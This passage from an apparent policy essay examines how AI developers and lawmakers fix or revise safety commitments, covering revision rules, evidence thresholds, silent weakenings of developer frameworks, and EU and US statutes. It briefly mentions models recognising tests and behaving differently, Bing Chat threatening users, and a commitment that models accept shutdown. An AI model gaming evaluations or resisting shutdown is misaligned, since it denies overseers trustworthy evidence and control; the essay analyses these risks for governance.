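| If tests cannot show that a model is below the threshold, we treat it as above. | Delaying a safe model does more harm than releasing a dangerous one. | Fix | Managers will be most tempted to decide in their own favour when the evidence is unclear. |
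| We will run this particular filter. | Attackers get round it, or engineers find something better. | Leave open | The company can fix the required performance and choose the tool later. |
| If the safeguards do not keep a model within the limit, we will not release it. | A rival will release a more dangerous model unless we release ours. | Fix, with an escape clause | Without this promise, the limit has no effect on what the company does. |
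| We will test every model before release and publish the results. | Tests reveal nothing about danger. | Fix the duty and leave the tests open | Outsiders can check it cheaply, and the company needs the results to revise everything else. |
| We will train our models never to help anyone make a biological weapon. | None found so far | Fix | Little is lost by fixing a rule that no known fact would overturn. |
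| Our models must accept shutdown. | Researchers find a reliable way to check a model's judgment. | Fix, with an escape clause | A company that profits from more independent models should not be the only judge of whether they deserve trust. |

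## Writing the revision rule and checking that it is kept

A company that has sorted its commitments into fixed and revisable ones still needs a rule for changing them. It will want to recalculate thresholds and replace old tests, and someone will eventually propose loosening a commitment that it meant to keep fixed. The rule should specify who may make such changes, on what grounds, when, and with what notice. Without one, whoever is in charge at the time will decide these things, probably when a product is nearly ready.

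### Who decides and who must agree

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a short revision rule. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that also oversees parts of the policy. The company publishes the new version on or before the day it takes effect and records the differences in a changelog.

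This rule only requires the board to consult the Trust, so the board can weaken the policy even if the Trust objects. The Trust has more power over the outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports, because the company needs its approval to appoint them.

When a company loosens a safety commitment, the people who propose and approve the change may gain from it, so someone who doesn't stand to gain should have to consent. Such consent hardly matters when the company tightens a commitment. Anthropic's existing criteria for its reviewers are suitable for choosing this person. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and reasons to be candid, and they must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there.

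An outsider with a veto could err in the other direction by keeping a useless safeguard, since it doesn't burden her and she may be blamed for an attack. A company can limit this risk by asking her only whether the evidence supports the change and giving her a deadline.

### Which grounds count

Companies usually want to revise a commitment for one of four reasons: new evidence about the danger, new evidence about a safeguard, rivals' actions, or cost. Each reason is relevant to different parts of a framework.

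| Ground | What it can justify changing | What it cannot justify changing |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence about the danger | Capability thresholds and the performance required of safeguards | The risk limit |
| New evidence about a safeguard | The choice of tool | The required performance |
| Rivals' conduct | Only what an escape clause allows | The baseline for measuring added risk |
| Cost | The choice between tools that perform equally well | The required performance |

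Cost can also be a reason to reconsider the risk limit, as the previous section explained, but the company should then argue openly that people ought to accept more risk. Rivals' conduct can justify tightening a commitment as well as loosening it. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own and no more expensive to adopt. People disagree about whether a rival's recklessness can justify loosening, and Anthropic's own case, discussed later, depends on the answer.

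A rule should also require the company to publish the evidence for a revision. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped treating a certain level of autonomous ability as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, explaining in the changelog that it no longer believed such abilities required them. That is the right kind of reason for a revision, but the entry cites no evidence for the new belief.

In the same revision, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, explaining that frequent testing had left its staff too little time to improve the tests. It also disclosed that it had missed the three-month deadline by three days. The explanation is plausible, but a company that relaxes a rule it has recently broken should expect readers to want evidence for its reasons.

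### How strong the evidence must be

The invented numbers from the earlier calculation show why loosening needs stronger evidence than tightening. There, wrongly loosening a commitment cost 100 and keeping a pointless safeguard cost 20. Let *q* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the danger is real. Loosening then has an expected cost of 100*q*, and keeping the safeguard has an expected cost of 20(1 − *q*). Loosening is better only if

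*q* < 20 / (100 + 20) = 1/6

The company should therefore loosen a safeguard only when the danger is less than about 17% likely to be real. For the same reason, it should adopt a new safeguard even when the danger is only 30% likely to be real.

Suppose the company starts 80% sure that the danger is real, which is odds of four to one. To bring that probability below one in six, or odds of one to five, it needs evidence more than 20 times as likely if the danger is absent as if it is real.

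The trial with 153 novices falls far short of this. It was so small that it had about a 64% chance of finding no significant difference even if the models doubled the odds of success. If the models had no effect, that chance was about 95%. The finding is therefore only about one and a half times as likely if the models are harmless as if they double the odds (0.95 / 0.64), and it should lower a manager's estimate of the danger from 80% to about 73%. This calculation uses only the fact that the difference was not significant. A fuller analysis would give a somewhat different figure, but it is very unlikely to be near 17%.

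The one-in-six figure depends on how bad an attack is compared with a wasted safeguard, and that comparison is partly a value judgment. A company that counted only the 10 units of harm it would bear itself would loosen the safeguard whenever the danger seemed less than two-thirds likely (20 / 30). Writing the figure into the rule beforehand is therefore better than leaving it to whoever reads the evidence.

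### Skewed evidence

All this assumes that the evidence is a fair sample of what there is to know. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) dispute this in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, arguing that who produces the evidence on AI harms and what is easy to study both skew it.

Some of the skew comes from selective disclosure. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily catch a model making openly hostile statements about a group, but subtler prejudice in its choice of words is harder to detect. There is also no record of harms that have not yet happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record encouraged engineers to neglect warnings.

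Finally, the companies that regulation would affect conduct or fund much of the research. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which for years cited scientific uncertainty as a reason for governments to wait. They object to requiring strong proof of harm before governments act, because governments may then never pass the rules that would produce that proof.

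Their argument about governments applies at least as strongly to a company that tests its own models. If critics must prove a danger before the company tightens a safeguard, the company gains by not looking for the danger. Requiring the company to disprove the danger before it loosens a safeguard gives it a reason to pay for good studies.

Selective publication also makes a favourable study less informative. Suppose a study finds no danger 80% of the time when there is none, and 4% of the time when the danger is real. That finding is 20 times as likely if the danger is absent. But if the company can run ten studies and publish only the most favourable, it will have at least one favourable study to publish 34% of the time even when the danger is real (1 − 0.96¹⁰). The published study is then only about three times as likely if the danger is absent. A manager who began 80% sure of the danger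 should still be 57% sure after reading it.

The skew can also exaggerate danger, because the easiest tests to run are written ones that a harmless model can pass. People who study AI risks for a living may also be slow to conclude that one of them is small. More importantly, if a company or its critics dismissed all reassuring evidence as biased, no finding could loosen a commitment, and they would be treating a nonbasic judgment as basic. It is better for the company to reduce the skew by announcing each study before it begins, publishing every result, and letting outsiders run the studies that matter most.

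### Review dates and notice

Fixed review dates help separate revisions from the pressure of a particular release. If a company may loosen its framework only in March and September, a manager who wants a looser threshold for a model due in June must wait or argue for using an escape clause. Fixed dates also make the company reconsider commitments nobody is complaining about, including ones that have become too weak.

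Anthropic revises its framework much more often than this. It issued four versions between 2 April and 8 July 2026, and on 2 December it still listed the last one as current. Frequent revision makes sense while a company is learning quickly, and one of the four versions gave the Trust its power to approve reviewers. But outsiders then have to keep checking which promises are in force. A company could avoid this by tightening its commitments whenever it likes and loosening them only on fixed dates.

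A company that publishes its new framework on the day it takes effect gives people outside the company no time to object. Thirty days' notice would let a researcher compare the two versions and point out, for example, that a threshold was no longer stated as a number. Changes that tighten the framework need no notice, because a delay would only prolong the danger.

### Changing a threshold after the results

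Medical researchers have long dealt with a related problem by choosing in advance a drug trial's primary outcome, the result by which they will judge the drug. If they could choose it after seeing the data, they could pick whichever result looked best, and a useless drug would often seem to work.

Researchers running a clinical trial may still need to amend their analysis plan, perhaps because a measurement proves impractical. *Safeguard Blinding in Data Governance* (2025), by the clinical trial industry groups ACRO and TransCelerate, quotes international guidelines that require researchers to finalise the analysis before anyone reveals which patients received which treatment. Until that is revealed, nobody can tell whether an amendment will favour the drug.

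Investigators also decide in advance when to end a trial early. A committee independent of the sponsor looks at the data at set times and recommends stopping if the drug is clearly harmful or clearly works. It needs a rule for this because repeated looks raise the risk of a false alarm. If a drug does nothing and the committee tests for an effect five times, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one is about 14%.

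A draft guideline allows more flexible trials, in which investigators can change the design partway through in response to the data if they planned the change beforehand. According to Bretz, Rantell and Koch in *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials*, the guideline does not cover trials with unplanned changes.

A safety framework can adopt the same rules. Before testing begins, the company should set its threshold and decide what will follow if a model crosses it. It should not loosen either for a model whose results it has seen. It can still plan some changes in advance. For example, it can promise to recalculate the threshold from the risk limit whenever an outside body changes its estimate of the number of attackers, so that nobody at the company chooses the new threshold.

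The ban need not apply to tightening commitments. If testers find a danger that nobody foresaw, the company should respond at once, as a doctor stops giving a drug that is harming patients.

One objection to naming tests in advance is that tests go out of date. In 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often and because fixed tests might miss new dangers. A company can meet this objection by fixing the threshold and letting its testers add tests, but it should not let them discard a test because they dislike the result.

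It is also harder to keep results from AI developers than from doctors. A trial has a beginning and an end, whereas a company tests one model after another and its managers can see where the scores are heading. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automating AI research. It rewrote that threshold later that month and revised it in April and July. The July version made clear that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

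In November the company announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The July revision therefore did not keep the company below the threshold. But outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have met an earlier version sooner, because it did not report its position under both versions.

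OpenAI faced similar timing in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the highest threshold for hacking ability in its framework. On the same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. The company had not changed the threshold to exclude Astra, but a company can also keep a threshold and weaken the requirements for models that meet it, so the ban should cover both kinds of change.

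A ban achieves little if nobody checks that it is kept. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, examined a random sample of 292 trials at German university hospitals whose investigators had publicly registered their primary outcomes. In 161 of the trials (55%), a primary outcome had changed at some point, and only two of those 161 disclosed the change in their published results. In 41 trials the latest registry entry matched the publication, so a reader could find the change only by checking older versions of the entry.

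More recent trials look no better. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) found that investigators had changed the registered outcomes in 51 of 54 trials, nearly always after they had finished collecting the main data or had published. They disclosed the changes in only five of the 51. Many changes made an outcome more specific, and some investigators may have updated the registry long after deciding on the change. But readers can't tell harmless changes from convenient ones unless the investigators explain them.

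### A sample clause

The following clause combines these choices. A company would have to adjust the numbers.

1. A change loosens this framework if the new text permits something that the old text forbade, or no longer requires something that the old text required. If a change loosens one point and tightens another, we will treat it as loosening.
2. The board may tighten the framework at any time. It may loosen the framework only on 1 March and 1 September, and only with the written consent of an outside reviewer who has no financial interest in the company.
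3. We will loosen a threshold or a safeguard only because of new evidence about the danger or the safeguard. We will name the belief that proved false and publish the evidence. The reviewer may consent only if she puts the chance that the danger is real below one in six.
4. We will rely only on studies that we announced before they began, and we will publish all their results.
5. At least 30 days before a looser text takes effect, we will publish it with a list of every change, the direction of each and our reasons.
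6. A looser threshold, or a looser consequence for crossing one, will apply only to models that we begin testing after it takes effect. A model that we have already tested stays under the old text until the reviewer has had it tested afresh.
7. This clause also governs changes to itself.

Paragraph 3 omits cost and competitors. Managers may still choose the cheaper of two filters that perform equally well, since that does not weaken any safeguard, and a separate escape clause can deal with competitors. Raising the risk limit would require a different procedure, because the company would be changing how much harm it accepts rather than correcting a false belief.

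Without the last paragraph, a board could delete the clause one day and loosen the framework the next. A determined board could still ignore that paragraph, but it would have to break a published rule in front of its staff and the reviewer, which is more awkward than using discretion it had kept for itself.

### Measuring silent revisions

Outsiders can check whether a company keeps to paragraph 5 by comparing the old text, the new text and the company's own account of the changes. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, did this for the twelve developers that had published frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Zhu collected 43 versions of the frameworks, including files that developers had replaced without changing the version number. Seven developers had published at least two numbered or dated versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across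 twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how strongly the developer was bound, what it would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" was material, but correcting a spelling mistake was not. Zhu then classified each change by what someone who read only the developer's account would learn. A change was announced if that reader would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction, partly announced if the account mentioned the commitment or its general type without giving the direction or the substance, and silent otherwise.

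If *M* is the number of material changes, *S* the number of silent ones and *P* the number of partly announced ones, then

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

Suppose a company makes 20 material changes, of which 6 are silent and 5 are partly announced. The strict rate counts both kinds and is 11/20, or 55%. The lenient rate counts only the silent changes and is 6/20, or 30%. The difference of 25 percentage points is the share of changes that the company partly announced.

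The developer had published an account of the revision for eight of the twelve pairs. These eight contained 392 material changes, with a strict rate of 64% and a lenient rate of 30%. So for about a third of the changes, readers could learn from the account roughly where the change was but not what it was.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them |
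|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
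| xAI, four revisions | 88 | no account | no account | 65% |

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's revision. Including them lowers the share to just under half.

Developers also announced weakenings less fully than strengthenings. By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight pairs. By the lenient measure, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Developers mentioned the two kinds of change about equally often, but described weakenings more vaguely.

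OpenAI promised in its first framework to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. The second version left outside testing to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its list of changes mentioned this. Meta greatly weakened its framework when it replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models, but it stated the change openly, so readers could argue about it.

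Long explanations didn't help much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but did not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes. Accounts with more separate items tended to do better, although eight pairs are too few to establish this.

A redline is a copy of a document with every edit marked. Anthropic published redlines for five of its eight revisions, though not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu traced one of the five, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes, four of which weakened the policy. The redline marked all five, but the written summaries did not identify two of them. Anthropic had described that revision's main changes as clarifications that did not significantly alter the policy. It may be right that they were not significant, because Zhu counted any change to what a commitment requires as material, however small.

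### How far to trust the figures

The coding is the study's main weakness. A Claude model, made by one of the companies under study, did the first round, and other runs and versions of Claude checked it. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled disputed cases, and no second person coded anything independently. The models' codes matched well on which changes were material and in which direction they went, but less well on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent. Agreement on that question was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

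The lenient rate depends most on these decisions. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Both rates also depend on how a document is divided. When Zhu counted sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that developers leave much of what they change unclear.

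An omission from a changelog doesn't show bad faith. Zhu suggests that people who write changelogs describe a revision by its main themes and overlook individual commitments. This would explain why changelogs are vague, but not why they describe weakenings more vaguely than improvements. Companies may want to look better than they are, or the writers may be more enthusiastic about what they have added.

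A weakening isn't always a mistake. A company that drops a useless biology test has weakened its framework in Zhu's sense but may have improved it. Changes that loosened a commitment in one way and tightened it in another also counted as weakenings, and without them the share falls from 75% to 70%. The study can show where a commitment became weaker, but to judge whether it should have, readers need to know which factual premise failed, and the company often hasn't said.

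### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Some laws already require companies to explain their revisions, as the next section describes, but a company can explain why it revised a framework without stating everything it changed.

The duty to list material changes would add little work, because the people who draft a new version can record their changes as they go. But the company would decide which changes are material, so it could leave an important one off the list. If it published only a redline, it could bury an important edit among dozens of trivial ones. Requiring both a list and a redline would make either problem easier to catch. The company must also keep old versions available. Anthropic published a list of changes to a separate compliance document but withdrew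 the three earlier versions, so nobody outside the company can check the list.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision shows what such a list would add. One of its thresholds had covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The new version covered only a model that "has been used" in this way, and dropped the figure and the dates. The company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". A list entry might have read: "AI research threshold: no longer covers models that could speed up research but have not yet done so; no longer gives a figure. Loosens." Readers could then have asked what DeepMind had learned about such models that made it safe to leave them out.

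## What regulators should put in statute and what they should leave adjustable

A legislature can fix a commitment more firmly than any company can, because a board that is willing to face criticism can delete its own revision rule but cannot repeal a law. However, a statute is slow to change in either direction, while a company that has fixed a commitment as a minimum can still tighten it the same day. If lawmakers write a number into a statute and it proves too lax, it stays in force until a majority passes another statute.

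Legislatures usually put the purpose and the main duties into the statute and delegate the numbers and methods to an agency, such as an environmental or food regulator, which can later change them by issuing a new rule. The purpose is typically close to a basic judgment, and the numbers depend on facts. But lawmakers, like companies, also have to ask who would change a provision, how quickly, and under whose influence.

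### Fixed bans and a movable number in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains provisions of both kinds. Article 5 bans certain practices, such as building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet, or using AI to infer the emotions of workers and pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. Only the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can change this list, by passing a new law. The Commission, the EU's executive, must consider every year whether the list needs changing.

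Some of these bans depend on facts. Lawmakers justified the ban on systems that infer emotions mainly on the grounds that they are unreliable and that employers and schools have power over the people they would be judging. If the systems became accurate, only the second reason would remain. A lawmaker who cared only about accuracy would then have grounds to lift the ban. It is still sensible to make the ban hard to lift, because companies that sell such systems will claim that theirs work.

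Parliament and the Council have already changed the list once. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers cited "technological and societal developments" since 2024, including the widespread use of such systems. They would presumably have condemned these images in 2024 too, but learning how many people would make them led them to adopt the bans.

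The change took about a year. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which proposed the amending law, is dated 19 November 2025. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records its vote on 16 June, and Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the date from which the bans apply. That is fast for a legislature, but developers can release several generations of models in that time.

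The new bans also adjust to some extent without amendment. A company that sells a general image generator breaks them if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the banned images and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work, so companies will have to use better filters as filters improve. But a company cannot be sure beforehand what a court will consider adequate.

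The Act's computing threshold works differently. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The amount of computation is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training begins and can't lower it by making the model do badly on a test.

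The Commission must amend this number when technical progress makes it outdated, for example when developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing. It does so by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The number also creates only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding it, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it.

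### The Code of Practice

The AI Act doesn't specify what a developer's safety framework should contain. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, does for developers that choose to sign it. Signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

Signatories must assess their framework at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. When they update it, they must add a changelog explaining how and why it changed. They must also send the new version within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. As Zhu notes, the Code does not require the changelog to identify every change to a commitment.

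The Code lets each signatory set the most important thresholds itself. The company defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable, though it has to justify these choices to the AI Office. Companies can therefore revise the thresholds as evidence changes, but they also gain the most from raising the limit on acceptable risk.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on the most capable models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws substantially harmonised and says together they amount to a national standard in practice, because developers release the same models across the country.

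The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, was the template for the other two. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. They must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a "material modification", publish the new text and a justification.

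SB 53 binds a company to its framework while the framework is in force, but lets the company rewrite it without anyone's approval. A company could weaken a threshold on Monday, release a model under the new threshold on Tuesday, and justify the change four weeks later. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework.

There is also some doubt about which document the duty covers. Anthropic keeps a compliance framework separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, and Zhu found that the framework's promise to justify updates within thirty days follows the statute almost word for word. If the duty covers only the framework, the company may be able to change the Responsible Scaling Policy without being legally required to justify the change.

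SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition excludes risks from information that people can already get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore point to a textbook that contains the same information, but not to a rival's model. California has thus fixed the baseline for measuring added risk, a baseline that companies have a strong incentive to move.

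The computing threshold is much more likely to go out of date. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A developer that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. SB 53 would no longer cover its new models, although they would be as dangerous as those it covers now. After four years the figure would be 6.25 × 10²⁴, and the EU's presumption would not apply either. Bengio and colleagues report that developers are also getting more out of models by letting them use more computing power while they answer. The state laws count computing used for training and later modifications, but not computing used to answer.

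California's AI law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. The department should prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training a model, and that outsiders can verify. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass.

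The department's instructions also have a gap, because they direct it to keep the definition of a covered model at "the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If leading developers soon train with 10²⁸ operations, the department might recommend a higher threshold, which would exempt older kinds of model from the law. A model that can help a novice make a weapon is still dangerous after a better model exists. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that it may then need to pass another law.

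New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same computing threshold, definition of catastrophic risk and 30-day rule as SB 53. The main difference is that the Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office may consider requiring developers to report or publish more than the Act requires, for instance after an incident. From 2028 it must recommend updates to the Act every year, but it has no express power to change the computing threshold.

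The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the threshold and the 30-day rule, and from 2029 it requires a state agency to issue yearly reports with any updates the agency recommends. Its new requirement is an annual audit, starting in 2028, by an auditor with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements. An auditor could discover that a company had changed its framework without justification, or had broken the framework while it was in force. But the audit covers compliance, so a company that properly published a bad justification would pass.

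| Provision | Facts likely to change | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU: list of banned practices | How people misuse AI; how well the banned systems work | Parliament and the Council, after a yearly review by the Commission |
| EU: threshold of 10²⁵ operations | The computing needed for a dangerous ability | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| EU Code: a signatory's risk levels and safeguards | Test results, attackers' methods, available safeguards | The company, which must send each update to the AI Office |
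| All three states: threshold of 10²⁶ operations | The computing needed for a dangerous ability | The legislature, after yearly recommendations |
| All three states: 50 people or $1 billion in damage | Few | The legislature |
| All three states: thresholds and safeguards in a developer's framework | Test results, attackers' methods, available safeguards | The developer, which must publish a justification within 30 days |
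| New York: what developers must report | Which information proves useful | The new office, by issuing a rule |

The American states have put the least durable number into statute and left the question of acceptable risk to the companies. None of the three laws forbids a developer to release a model it has found to be dangerous, unless the developer's own framework does. New York's lawmakers passed a bill in June 2025 that prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text omits this prohibition. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). "Unreasonable" is vague, but lawmakers could have replaced it with a number or told the new office to define it.

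### Ozone and the Clean Air Act

For more than fifty years, American air quality law has set the goal in statute and left the numerical limits to an agency. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit common pollutants to the level "requisite to protect the public health", with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1977 Congress also required the EPA to review each limit every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee.

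The limit for ozone, the main ingredient of smog, shows how this has worked.

| Year | Limit, in parts per million | Averaged over | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 0.08 (ozone and related pollutants) | 1 hour | First limit |
| 1979 | 0.12 (ozone only) | 1 hour | Looser |
| 1993 | 0.12 | 1 hour | No change |
| 1997 | 0.08 | 8 hours | Stricter |
| 2008 | 0.075 | 8 hours | Stricter |
| 2015 | 0.070 | 8 hours | Stricter |
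| 2020 | 0.070 | 8 hours | No change |

The 1997 ozone limit was a response to studies showing that people had lung problems after breathing ozone for several hours, even at levels below the old limit. Congress didn't have to vote on the new number, and the limit's purpose stayed the same.

Industry groups challenged the 1997 limits in court, arguing that the EPA should have weighed the cost of meeting them. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the agency may not consider cost when it sets these limits. States may consider cost when they decide how to meet the limits, for instance by choosing between controls on power stations and on cars. The revision rule in the previous section treats cost the same way.

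The Court also rejected a claim that Congress had given away its lawmaking power. A lower court had found the EPA's reading of its instructions too open-ended to be constitutional. The Supreme Court read "requisite" to mean sufficient but no more than necessary, and held that this gave the agency enough guidance.

Scientists have not identified a level of ozone below which everybody is safe, so if the EPA had to remove all risk regardless of cost, it might have to set the limit at zero. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote separately that the Act does not require the agency to remove all risk. The EPA therefore has to make a value judgment about how much risk is tolerable, and it does so while choosing a number that looks purely scientific. Congress could have avoided this by stating a risk limit in the Act.

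### The Delaney clause

In 1958 Congress took the opposite approach with the Delaney clause, which prohibited regulators from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. It made no exception for small doses. Congress passed a similar clause for colourings in 1960.

This was a reasonable rule when Congress adopted it. Nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen, few chemicals were known to be carcinogens, and chemists could detect only fairly large amounts of them in food. A substance that broke the rule was therefore quite likely to be dangerous. The rule was also easy to defend against manufacturers, since they could not argue that their product posed only a small cancer risk.

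These premises gradually stopped holding as science improved. Laboratories tested more chemicals on animals at high doses and found more carcinogens. Chemists learned to measure residues in parts per billion rather than parts per million, so they found traces of pesticides in processed food that had seemed free of them. The law treated many of these traces as additives, so more food broke the rule even though it was no more dangerous than before.

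Regulators tried to make an exception for trivial risks, but the courts stopped them. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the clause for colourings required a ban on two dyes used in cosmetics, even though the government put the lifetime risk of cancer from one of them, Orange No. 17, at one in 19 billion. In 1992 another court rejected a similar exception for pesticides in processed food.

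The clause could even make food less safe. The National Research Council pointed out in its 1987 report *Regulating Pesticides in Food* that the clause could keep a new pesticide with a very small cancer risk off the market while farmers went on using older, more dangerous ones.

In 1996, thirty-eight years after passing the Delaney clause, Congress removed pesticide residues from it through the Food Quality Protection Act, which instead required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result". Regulators must normally add a tenfold margin of safety for children, and they must review each pesticide every fifteen years. The original clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration used it to withdraw approval for the colouring Red No. 3 because it causes cancer in male rats, though the agency said the process responsible does not occur in humans.

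The Delaney clause probably rested on something close to a basic judgment, that nobody should give people cancer by selling them food. But the clause fixed a different rule, which takes effect whenever a laboratory finds a carcinogen and which depended on what laboratories could detect in 1958. In the Clean Air Act, Congress fixed the purpose and let the EPA change the limits, so better measurements made them more accurate.

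An AI law could repeat the Delaney mistake. Suppose a statute banned any model that gave testers even one dangerous biological answer, and a certain model gives one in 0.1% of attempts. Testers who try ten times have about a 1% chance of getting such an answer, while testers with software that tries 10,000 times are almost certain to get one. The model would be lawful one year and banned the next because the testers had better tools. The analogy is imperfect, since attackers can use the same software and one dangerous answer may do more harm than a trace of dye. These differences are reasons to limit how easily a determined attacker can get useful help, and to let an agency revise the test as attackers improve.

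### Where the comparison with AI fails

A five-year review, like the EPA's for ozone, would be far too slow for AI. The EPA has often finished its reviews years late, including one in 1993 that health groups had sued to obtain, but ozone doesn't change, so a limit based on old studies still protected people. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the eight-week laboratory trial with novices described earlier. Even California's yearly recommendations may be out of date by the time the legislature acts on them.

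Exposure to ozone is also easy to measure. Instruments across the country record how much is in the air, and researchers can compare hospital admissions on days with high and low ozone, or ask volunteers to exercise in a room with a known amount of the gas. Nobody has comparable records of attacks with AI-designed weapons, so an AI regulator has to rely on indirect evidence such as tests and laboratory trials. Models can also recognise some tests and behave differently in them.

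Finally, the EPA has its own data and scientists, whereas state AI regulators depend largely on developers for information. California and New York receive summaries of companies' assessments of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months, but neither law gives officials the right to test a model. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that overseers must be able to evaluate what they oversee, and that they become less able to do so as AI systems become more capable. Rost compared only six arrangements, was the only person rating them, and acknowledges that the cases can't show whether the problem comes from capable systems or weak institutions. Better institutions would help in either case. An agency that can change a threshold needs its own testers so that it doesn't have to rely on the evidence companies choose to send.

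Letting an agency set the numbers is more important for AI than for pollution, because AI changes faster. It is also riskier, because an AI agency would have weaker evidence with which to resist pressure.

### Lobbying

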